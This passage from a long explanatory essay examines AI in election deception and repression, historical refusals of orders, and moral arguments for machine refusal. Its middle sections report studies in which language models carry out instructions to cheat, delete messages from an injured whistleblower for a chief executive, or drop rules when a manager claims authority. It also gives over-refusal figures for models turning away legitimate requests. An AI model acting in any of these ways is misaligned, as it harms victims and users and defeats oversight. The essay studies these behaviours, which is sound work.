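| A machine posing as a person | A chatbot introduces itself as human | No difference from one that admits to being AI |
| A hidden aim | An assistant slips one side's case into other topics | 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks |
| Impersonation of a real person | A call in a candidate's cloned voice | Not tested |
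| Turnout suppression | A notice gives the wrong polling day | Not tested |

Chen and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was human. Their result suggests that this lie adds little to persuasion when the argument is the same. The result can't be extended to a chatbot that claims to be the voter's own senator or an election official, because people follow instructions from such figures without weighing an argument.

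Turnout suppression differs even more. A voter who believes a false polling date loses their vote after reading one sentence, without changing their opinion, so the finding that persuasion takes long conversations does not apply. No responsible researcher could send voters a false date before a real election to see how many stayed home, so the evidence has to come from cases where people did something similar without ethics review.

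### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in what sounded like the voice of President Joe Biden. It told them to save their vote for November, as though voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Officials estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out.

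Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted being behind the call. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, and the magician told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and about a dollar's worth of software. Bloomberg reported that the voice came from a tool made by ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. The calls had already gone out by then. To prevent this, a provider would have had to block the cloning of a president's voice in advance. That rule is much easier to write than one that separates honest from dishonest political argument.

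The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million over the false caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The state prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted Kramer of all charges in June 2025. Kramer claimed the calls were meant to warn the country about AI. The defense also argued that Biden was not a candidate in the primary, and that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved its date.

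Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the call. Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won easily through write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. His win is only weak evidence that the call failed, since a few hundred lost votes would have made no visible difference. AI made the message cheap and convincing, but a human impersonator could also have recorded it, and the call still depended on someone with a list of phone numbers and a company willing to dial them.

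### The annulled Romanian election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had little support in most polls before Romania's presidential election and declared no campaign spending. On November 24, 2024, he won the first round with about 23 percent of the vote. On December 6, two days before the scheduled runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It cited undeclared financing and the manipulation of voters, including through the "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and AI.

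The court relied heavily on intelligence summaries that Romania's president had released two days earlier. These described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, operators who coordinated through the messaging app Telegram, and payments to influencers. TikTok later reported removing a network of more than 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake likes and followers to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. This is good evidence of coordinated and partly automated promotion. Fake engagement can make a video look popular, which may lead TikTok's recommendation system to show it to more real users.

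The published documents contain much less about generative AI. They do not show that language models wrote the campaign's messages or talked to voters, so the evidence does not support the claim that the election was overturned because of AI-written propaganda. The documents also do not show how many votes the accounts won. Romanian officials blamed Russia, but the summaries offered little public proof. The Romanian news site Snoop also reported that one influencer campaign that helped Georgescu was funded with money that tax investigators had traced to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate.

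In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It acknowledged that the effect of an online campaign on a result is hard to prove. Romania barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, who inherited many of Georgescu's supporters, won about 41 percent of the first-round vote but lost the runoff. His result suggests that much of the support was real by then, though the earlier campaign and anger at the annulment may both have helped create it.

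### The 2026 US midterms

AI deception in elections around the world in 2024 was more limited than researchers had expected, according to *Generative Propaganda* (2025). People who made political content with AI often made its use obvious or used it to promote their own side, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. By 2026, American campaigns were using AI much more openly against their opponents.

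Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the election cycle, most of them unlabeled. Campaigns and their allies had spent over $137 million on such ads by mid-October, according to Chris Walker (2026) in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*. Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Federal law does not regulate the practice, though about half the states do, as Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. An ad that puts made-up words in an opponent's mouth is deceptive if viewers take it for real footage, but the count also includes obvious caricatures, so the number of deceptive ads is lower than the total.

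Campaigns also use AI in less visible ways than ads. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Content that detection software identified as AI-generated rose significantly, campaigns often failed to disclose it, and challengers used more of it than incumbents. The study counts a policy page drafted by a model as well as a fake photograph, so it measures how common AI content is rather than how often campaigns use it to deceive people. The software also makes mistakes, and the data stop before the midterm year.

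After the vote, Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had failed. Republicans made most of the ads but suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results make it unlikely that AI ads gave their makers a large advantage, but they can't show that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and voters had many other reasons to turn against the president's party. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

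The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against false stories about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, but follow-up tests found that they could still produce fake election images. Most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, including those they had generated themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot to check a suspected fake may therefore get a wrong answer.

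Experts also worry that voters who see many fakes will begin to doubt genuine footage, as Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. That doubt could help any politician caught on camera, whichever party made the fakes, and comparing the results of individual races would not reveal it. Public ad counts would also miss a false polling date sent to a few thousand phones, because they cover what campaigns broadcast.

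## Evidence on whether people refuse orders that machines would carry out

Steve Kramer's robocall in New Hampshire needed a magician to make the recording and a telephone company to carry it, and either could have declined. A government that wants to arrest thousands of protesters needs far more helpers, including police officers, clerks, jailers and judges. According to an old argument, their reluctance limits what rulers can do. If so, replacing them with obedient machines would remove that limit.

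### The claim that rulers need willing helpers

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked where a tyrant would get enough eyes to spy on his subjects if they did not lend him their own. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this idea in 1973. He argued that a ruler's money, skilled staff and power to punish all depend on people who obey, so protesters should try to get those people to stop. Critics replied that a ruler may not need the people he oppresses. For example, a government with oil revenue and loyal troops from another region can survive a strike by a minority it despises.

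Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply the argument to AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They write that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and have to earn and keep their loyalty. AI that surpassed human experts could do these people's jobs while remaining loyal to a single person. A leader could then seize power with few human helpers, withstand a general strike, and later replace even the coup's supporters. Robot soldiers would not be essential, because loyal AI in government offices could help with surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of opponents.

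They do not expect AI systems to obey leaders blindly by default, since armies and governments will face pressure to make the systems follow the law. In one of their scenarios, military robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. All of this requires AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, when they wrote. But AI has already replaced some people, as in the Chinese religious-affairs office that swapped teams of analysts for an AI assistant.

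A government can need many people to carry out repression and still find enough of them. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of about 16 million. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance "a crucial check on power", but one of their examples shows how a ruler can get around it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned less than a year later.

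Replacing officials who refuse an order can make it much more likely to get through, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an order has to pass through ten officials, each with a 10 percent chance of refusing. All ten will comply about 35 percent of the time. If the ruler can replace each official who refuses with one substitute, who is just as likely to comply, the order gets through about 90 percent of the time.

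### Leipzig and Beijing in 1989

By the autumn of 1989, crowds in the East German city of Leipzig were marching every Monday against the communist government. On October 8 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party chiefs to stop any further "riots" before they started. The historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999), describes the plan for the next day's march. About 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi troops and factory militiamen were to keep people from gathering. If a march formed, they would split it, surround each group and arrest the ringleaders. The authorities also told hospitals to prepare extra beds and blood, according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*.

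Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came. At 6:35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's agreement to protect his own forces instead of attacking the marchers. Helmut Hackenberg, who was running the local party, then ordered the forces to take no action unless the marchers attacked, which they never did. Hackenberg had also asked Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, whether to break up the march at the railway station. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

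It's unclear how much of this was disobedience. According to *October 9, 1989*, by Leipzig's Museum in der Runden Ecke, Hackenberg revoked the order on his own because nobody could reach Honecker by phone. In Hertle's account, though, the minister had already agreed to hold back, and the unexpected size of the crowd had left the commanders unwilling to act. They may not have wanted to hurt people, or they may just have seen that the plan would fail.

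Refusal is easier to see in the lower ranks. Five militia companies turned out at only 40 to 58 percent strength, and Hertle writes that the missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. Some riot police in Berlin and Leipzig had also refused to beat demonstrators, and later that month the opposition paper telegraph (1989) still could not find out what had happened to those officers. Obedient machines would have filled the gaps in the militia, but 8,000 machines would still have faced 70,000 people, and someone would have had to order them to use enough force to overcome the crowd.

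The Chinese government had faced a similar choice a few months earlier. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused an order to enforce martial law against the protesters in Beijing. A video of his six-hour court-martial surfaced in November 2025. Xu told the judges that sending armed troops against civilians would lead to bloodshed, and that a commander who carried out martial law badly would become "a sinner in history", according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. He also said that the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025).

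The army removed Xu, who later went to prison, and the 38th entered Beijing under other officers. On June 3 and 4, soldiers killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates. Beijing's crowds had been larger than Leipzig's, so crowd size can't explain why Leipzig ended differently. A more likely reason is that China's leaders had settled on force and kept looking until they found commanders who would use it. In Leipzig, the security forces had no order from Berlin to intervene once the march was under way, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that subordinates' reluctance matters most when their leaders are also hesitating.

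### Soldiers who desert a losing side

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, and large nonviolent campaigns were especially likely to bring this about.

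However, soldiers also abandon governments that are already failing. If they wait until the opposition looks likely to win, defections will be correlated with its success even if they had little effect on the outcome. Davidson and colleagues cite Naunihal Singh's 2014 book on military coups as evidence that soldiers often refuse to take part in them. But Singh explains the outcome of coups largely by what soldiers expect one another to do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) concludes from the book that visible signs of who is in control and who has support influence military units. On this account, soldiers may refuse mainly because of who they expect to win, with conscience playing little part.

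This weakens the evidence that moral refusal brings down governments more than it weakens the warning about AI. A government loses a soldier's service whether the soldier deserts out of self-interest or on principle. A machine has no career or family to protect by joining the winning side early, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove both kinds of desertion.

AI might also prevent defections without replacing any soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over more work, raises the possibility that a state could predict unrest and shut it down early. Beraja and colleagues' evidence from China, where face recognition seemed to dampen peaks in unrest, is consistent with this. If the commanders in Leipzig gave up because of the size of the crowd, a government that can keep such crowds from forming will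 seldom find out whether its police would refuse orders.

### Obedience in the laboratory

Unlike history, an experiment can vary the orders people receive. The psychologist Stanley Milgram published the most famous such experiment in 1963, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes it. Forty men aged 20 to 50 came to Yale University believing they were helping with a study. An experimenter told each of them to give another man electric shocks for wrong answers, using 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter replied with set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue." Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65 percent, went all the way to 450 volts.

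Milgram's other versions of the experiment produced very different rates of obedience. When two supposed fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 people went to the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer did a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The last result counts against the idea that the public is safer when repression needs many people to carry it out, because a police state divides its work in much the same way. For example, the clerk who compiles a list never has to touch the people on it.

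Later research makes the 65 percent figure look less typical. In 2014, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment and found that about 44 percent of participants gave the maximum shock. In 2020, Perry and other colleagues analyzed Milgram's unpublished records and found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Some of those who continued therefore probably did so because they doubted the shocks were real.

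Modern replications of Milgram's study stop at 150 volts for ethical reasons, so they can't show how many people would go to 450. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70 percent of American participants were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in the matching version of Milgram's study. In a 2017 Polish study, 72 of 80 people pressed all ten switches they were asked to press. People today don't seem much better at refusing an authority who is in the room.

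### People and models given the same dishonest instructions

None of these studies included a machine, but *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared people and machines directly. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them, with higher reports earning more money. Some asked the agent to cheat as much as possible by always reporting a six. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 human agents, who earned money for following them, and to language models. A second experiment used a tax game in which hiding income reduced a payment to the Red Cross.

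Across the two experiments, people carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 60 percent in the tax game and about 95 percent in the die-roll task, where GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time and the open-weight Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent.

Most warnings helped only a little. Köbis and colleagues tested a general reminder about fairness, a statement that false reports are dishonest, and a flat prohibition, placing each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, any of these made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the request, where a user who wants to cheat has no reason to put it.

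Machines can also make it easier to ask for something wrong. In separate experiments, about 95 percent of people who reported their own die rolls were honest. When people set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The dial let people get the machine to cheat without telling it to. By analogy, a police chief could ask a system to minimize disorder without writing an order to persecute anyone.

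The experiments probably overstate how often police officers would refuse orders. The human agents were anonymous, only small sums were at stake, and nobody could punish them. Riot police who refused in 1989 had much more to lose, and Milgram got 65 percent of his volunteers to obey although he could not punish them. The gap between how often people and machines refuse may therefore be narrower where a commander has power over the people receiving the orders.

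### How refusal varies by model and by request

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and later tests found larger differences between models. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models act as an agent that monitored employees' messages at an invented company. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, plans to tell the authorities, and then sends a message from the basement asking for help because he is bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and wants the man's messages deleted. The agent is instructed to obey the chief executive and protect profits.

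Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models, which deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve models did so at least half the time, and the other four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 deleted them every time, while its later GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Newer models were not always better, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro deleted the messages in nine of ten runs. The study tested a single scenario with no human comparison group, and some models may have realized it was a test.

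Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four that never deleted the messages, although it had followed nearly every instruction to lie about die rolls. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight models on 322 requests to violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the requests, and both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o refused more than 98 percent. Presumably their developers had trained them to recognize war crimes and had given little thought to die rolls. The military requests were also blatant. A request to match two lists of names, one of them from a protest, would be much harder to recognize as harmful.

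Rank can influence models as well as people. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), AI agents complied with unsafe requests more often when they had the lower status in a conversation. The agents tested in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) largely stopped following a rule once a manager claimed to authorize an exemption, and a secret police officer could make the same claim.

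Studies in which models imitate Milgram's volunteers provide weaker evidence, because they reveal little about whether a model would obey in its own work. *PAVE* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which GPT models playing the participants gave escalating shocks, as people had. But those models were predicting what a person would do, and their training data probably included accounts of the original experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran several classic psychology experiments on AI agents, found that some effects appeared only when the researchers named the experiment.

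The evidence suggests that people do refuse such orders, but unreliably, and often too late or in numbers too small to matter. Whether a machine refuses depends on how its developer built it and on whether the request resembles anything in its training. The main difference may be that people refuse one at a time, whereas copies of the same model tend to respond alike. A government can retrain an open-weight model to obey and then run many copies of it, while the East German authorities had to worry about each militiaman who might stay at home. A provider can likewise train every copy of its model to decline, for as long as it controls the model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares such a refusal to that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, though whether a company should make that choice for everyone who uses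 its model is a moral question.

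## Moral arguments for and against machine refusal

The four main arguments for having machines decline to help with repression concern complicity in someone else's wrongdoing, the limits of a government's authority, the harm to citizens who have to judge their rulers, and the loss of the check that reluctant people used to provide. Most of these arguments do not require the machine to be a moral agent, meaning something that can understand moral reasons and act on them. A bank vault's designers had good reasons to make it stay shut, even though nobody praises the vault for doing so, and developers may have equally good reasons to build a model that declines.

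### Complicity

The argument from complicity has three premises:

1. Censoring lawful speech, manipulating voters and punishing peaceful critics are serious wrongs.
2. Writing the code, letters or lists for these tasks contributes to them.
3. People should not knowingly and voluntarily contribute to someone else's serious wrong, unless doing so prevents something worse.

It follows that anyone who knows what the work is for should normally decline it. Philosophers disagree mainly about what makes a contributor accountable.

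Christopher Kutz's influential theory in *Complicity* (2000) bases complicity on intention. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) explains that Kutz holds people accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say "we did it". Kutz applies the same reasoning to Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. Miriam can't escape accountability by saying "I only work in the lab", because her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

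Kutz thinks Miriam could not sincerely keep up this excuse. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves very well, and proposes testing whether a person's account of their job fits the rules and aims of their institution. By that test, an engineer who maintains a censorship office's classifier can't call the job neutral data work, because the office judges the work by whether it removes the posts the office wants removed. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers is in a different position, because its business would do just as well if no censor used the model. Kutz treats such cases separately, as facilitation, in which someone aids a wrong without meaning to promote it.

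A theory from Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin fits these companies better because it does not require a shared purpose. *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could help cause, someone else's wrong. The contributor must act voluntarily and know about both the contribution and the wrong. According to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the theory to fertility medicine, culpable ignorance also counts. A provider therefore can't avoid complicity by deliberately ignoring what its customers do.

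Blame comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the pair's 2013 book, gives their formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely and knowingly they acted. B is the badness of the main wrong, C is the size of the contribution, and S is the extent to which the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose, with invented scores between 0 and 1, that police use a general-purpose model to pick out protesters for arrest. B is 0.9, C is 0.3, and S is 0 because the provider does not share the police's purpose. While the provider has little idea that this is happening, R might be 0.1, which gives a blame score of 0.027. If its investigators find the account and the provider does nothing, R might rise to 0.9 and the score to 0.243. The provider's blame has grown ninefold although the model's contribution has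 not changed. Nobody can really measure these quantities, but the example shows why discovering an operation changes what a provider ought to do.

The same summary distinguishes people who contribute to a wrong from full partners in it. A researcher who improves face recognition contributes to later misuse but may deserve no blame. Consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are wrongdoers in their own right. A model that writes custom software for a police ministry does the same kind of work as the consultants, even if its provider has never heard of the ministry.

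All these theories assume someone who knows and chooses, so they apply to a model only if it is a moral agent. Boland (2025), in *Moral Responsibility or Obedience*, argues that systems able to plan, reflect and weigh values have at least the beginnings of responsibility. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury warns against "moral outsourcing", in which people describe software as though it were a person and then blame it for what its makers did. In a talk quoted in Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023), she points out that nobody complains about "my racist toaster". The case for declining does not depend on who is right. Any blame a model can bear adds to its makers' blame and does not replace it.

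### If someone else would do it anyway

In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin a rather immaterial point because "they could buy CS gas from the US." In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument. On this view, a sale is permissible if its victims would have been no better off without it. The argument looks even stronger for AI than for tear gas, because a user can switch to another model within seconds, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

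In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover accepted part of the argument. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes, Glover held that an act is not wrong if it truly makes no difference, but that people are bad at recognizing such acts. He imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 baked beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, yet the whole village goes without lunch. Glover therefore counts each bandit's share of the harm as one whole lunch.

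Glover also described a "size illusion", in which people mistake a small share of a total for a small effect on anyone. If a model's refusal prevents 1 percent of 10,000 threatening letters, the campaign goes ahead almost unchanged, but 100 people receive no threat.

Bernard Williams objected to utilitarianism, which judges acts only by the total good they produce. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, an unemployed chemist with small children who opposes chemical weapons. An older colleague can get George a job developing them, and if George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Utilitarians should tell George to accept. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, rather than for what others do. A careful AI company can face the same problem, because a government it turns away may choose a supplier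 with weaker safeguards, and the company will no longer see what the government is doing. Williams's objection works less well for the model itself, since the objection relies on a person having convictions and a life that the job would damage.

In Williams's other case, a traveler called Jim can save 19 villagers from massacre by soldiers if he shoots a twentieth. Christensen discusses a variation by Victor Tadros in which the soldiers plan to kill only one villager and offer Jim some jellybeans to do it for them. Tadros thinks Jim would surely be wrong to accept, even though the villager dies either way. Selling AI services to a secret police force looks more like the jellybean case, because the seller gains and the victims do not. Christensen notes that Jim must intend a death, whereas an arms dealer only needs the customer to pay. But Christensen suggests that the dealer still exploits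 the victims by treating their danger as a chance to make money.

The claim that a sale makes no difference is often false. Christensen notes that another seller in the market can push prices down, so that a government buys more. A company that never checks whether its help matters also acts wrongly, even if the help turns out not to matter. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, an article on drug policy, describes a view that someone who sells a gun to a murderer is complicit even if the murderer could have bought one elsewhere.

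A refusal can also influence other suppliers. Williams doubted that George's decision would, because hardly anyone would hear of it, but a leading AI company's decision can be international news. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, wrote that acts of moral independence weaken the social pressure on everyone else. If each of three companies helps a censor because the other two would, each company's excuse depends on choices the others could make differently.

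### The limits of a government's authority

Suppose a flood agency orders people to leave a valley. They have good reason to obey, because the agency's engineers know which dike is failing and the residents do not. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that legitimate authority normally works like this, by helping people do what they already have reason to do. An order to arrest everyone who complained about the dike does nothing of the kind. The argument from authority generalizes the point:

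1. A government's order gives people a reason to help only if the government has the authority to give it.
2. No government has the authority to punish or silence people for peaceful opposition, or to stay in power by deceiving voters.
3. An order to help with these things therefore gives nobody a reason to help, while the harm to the victims is a reason to decline.

Disobeying such an order can even be a form of loyalty. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) describes resistance as a duty to uphold a country's founding terms when the people in power violate them. The argument applies directly to engineers and companies, who then cannot excuse their actions by saying the government ordered them. Boland cites the same principle from the Nuremberg trials, where following orders did not absolve anyone who had a moral choice. A model that is not a moral agent has no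 duty to obey, so the argument bears only on how its makers should build it.

One objection to refusal is that elected governments, not companies, should decide what counts as repression. Hall sets out both sides in *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test of how models respond to authoritarian requests. Countries already have elections, laws and courts, and it would be dangerous to let private companies dictate which requests from an elected government are acceptable. This is a good reason for companies to help with many policies that their employees dislike, such as raising taxes or tightening border controls. It is a much weaker reason to help a government silence its critics or mislead voters, because an election gives a government authority only if people are able to criticize it and vote it out.

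The objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else will do the work anyway. A company's refusal is hardly a veto over the government if the ministry can easily find another supplier. If no one else can do the work, refusing makes a difference, but the company then has a good deal of power over public policy and needs a much better justification for refusing. A few companies with far better models than everyone else's are closer to this second case, so they should refuse only in clear cases and publish their rules.

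The argument from authority also supports *helping* some people to break rules. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 test cases with the help of an AI model. In most of them, a user wanted to get around a rule that was obviously unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or imposed by a body with no right to impose it. One user was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Across 18 versions of current models, 75.4 percent of the responses to these cases gave no usable help, including some that were sympathetic. The figure was still 59.6 percent after excluding requests that called for dangerous knowledge.

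The models often identified the problem with the rule, discussing it in 57.5 percent of the cases. Grok-4 helped most often, 58 percent of the time, but it also helped in a third of the cases where the rule was fair, so it was more permissive without being much better at distinguishing fair rules from unfair ones. A model that refuses both to help a ministry find dissidents and to help dissidents avoid the ministry is not neutral, because the ministry has other ways to find them.

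### Citizens who have to judge their rulers

A government that claims to serve its people has to let them judge how well it does. They cannot judge a flood agency if it has hidden the number of dead, jailed the reporter who counted them, or sent its critics to vote on the wrong day. Censorship and voter manipulation therefore wrong the whole public as well as the person whose post disappears or whose vote is lost. This argument applies to opposition parties as much as to governments. It also gives anyone who can easily prevent the harm a reason to prevent it, so it holds whether or not the machine is a moral agent.

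But refusals can silence citizens too. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, whereas normally only the user sees a refusal. Refusals also affect drafting, translating and organizing, which social media moderators never touched. And if developers train a restriction into a model's weights, every copy has it, including copies in countries whose governments never asked for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a related complaint that private companies set rules for speech on a huge scale, outside the institutions whose authority the public recognizes.

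Refusals leave more people with no help at all when they come from identical copies of one model. Suppose three human printers each turn away 10 percent of political pamphlets, and their decisions are unrelated. Only one writer in a thousand will be refused by all three. If the three shops instead use the same model, and it declines 10 percent of pamphlets, a writer refused at one shop will be refused at the others, so one writer in ten will get nothing printed.

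The best answer to this objection is to refuse fewer things. Protecting citizens' judgment justifies refusing to forge a notice from an election office. It does not justify refusing to write an unpleasant but honest attack on a candidate, or to answer a question about how past governments forged such notices. A rule against particular acts does not restrict opinions, while a rule against "political manipulation" could cover almost any campaign leaflet. Competition between models also helps, provided that their rules differ.

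Ball and Hackemann warn that better safety methods also equip censors. They do not want the research to stop, because badly trained chatbots have harmed people and criminals would benefit from models without safeguards. They propose independent audits, worldwide tests for suppressed information, and competition between providers. They also fairly consider the views of people who would go further. Nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for radical pamphlets, and some see jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) as a kind of insurance for freedom, much like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship.

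Stopping the research would do little to hinder censors, who already have what they need. Ball and Hackemann themselves note that a provider can add hidden instructions to a model at almost no cost. Their warning supports openness more than it supports stopping the research, because outsiders can test a published list of refusals far more easily than a secret one.

### A replacement for reluctant people

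Governments have always depended on people to carry out repression, and some of those people have refused. If machines do the work, that check disappears unless someone builds another into the machines or the laws around them. This argument is about the design of institutions, and it treats a model's refusal as a safeguard that works whether or not the model disapproves of repression.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, which would be a reason to worry less. A ruler can keep officials loyal by threatening their families or careers, but threats don't work on a machine, which has nothing to lose. Automation may also leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The paper may be right, but this gives dissidents little protection for now. A government can retrain a model instead of threatening it, and an unpredictable model could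 cause too many arrests as easily as too few.

A better objection is that a machine's refusal does not preserve the old check of people refusing orders, because it mostly reflects what one company decided in advance, while each police officer sees a different part of what is happening. That check often failed, though, as the record of human obedience shows. Machine refusal could catch more of the obvious cases, such as a request to identify everyone at a vigil, but it would do worse when only someone who was there could recognize the wrong. The strongest protection would therefore have the machine decline the clearest cases and keep people in the decisions that lead to an arrest.

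### When the model cannot see enough

Much of the case against machine refusal is that harmful requests can be worded the same way as legitimate ones. Hall gives the example of an official who wants to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could describe ordinary administration or part of a censorship system. A model that refused every ambiguous request would be useless to honest officials, who send most of them.

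People often lack context too. A clerk who formats a list may not know what it is for, but the clerk can ask, and so can a model. The provider can also look at other requests from the same account. Models do not always use the context they have. Those in Hall's tests helped with nearly every request to edit code plainly written for an authoritarian purpose. Lack of context is a good reason to help with a request that looks innocent, but it does not justify helping when a file is called "critics to detain".

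Checking every request in depth would be slow and annoying. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, suggest that a machine should consider declining only when something about a command triggers this. It would then check whether the task is feasible and safe, whether it violates a legal or moral norm, and whether doing it now is efficient. For the tasks discussed here, suitable triggers might be a list of named people, a category defined by political opinion, or an instruction to link posts to their authors' identities.

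Once something has triggered a closer look, the arguments above suggest several tests. The task should have a published legal basis consistent with human rights, and a court, auditor or someone else the requester doesn't control should be able to stop it. The most important test is who the target is and why, since the same software can look for a violent suspect or for a protest's organizers. Openness also matters, because citizens can't object to a system they have never heard of. Police may have good reason to keep a suspect's name secret for a while, but they seldom have good reason to hide the existence of a whole program.

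Scale and reversibility affect how much harm a mistake does. Removing a wrong label from a post takes a minute, but nobody can give back a month in jail or make an exile's home address secret again. These tests should not simply be added up. A secret program without a legal basis might still have a legitimate target, but if a program targets peaceful critics for their criticism, doing well on the other five tests cannot make up for it. Many governments have persecuted people openly, under valid laws and with judges' approval.

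### A flood and a classifier for rumors

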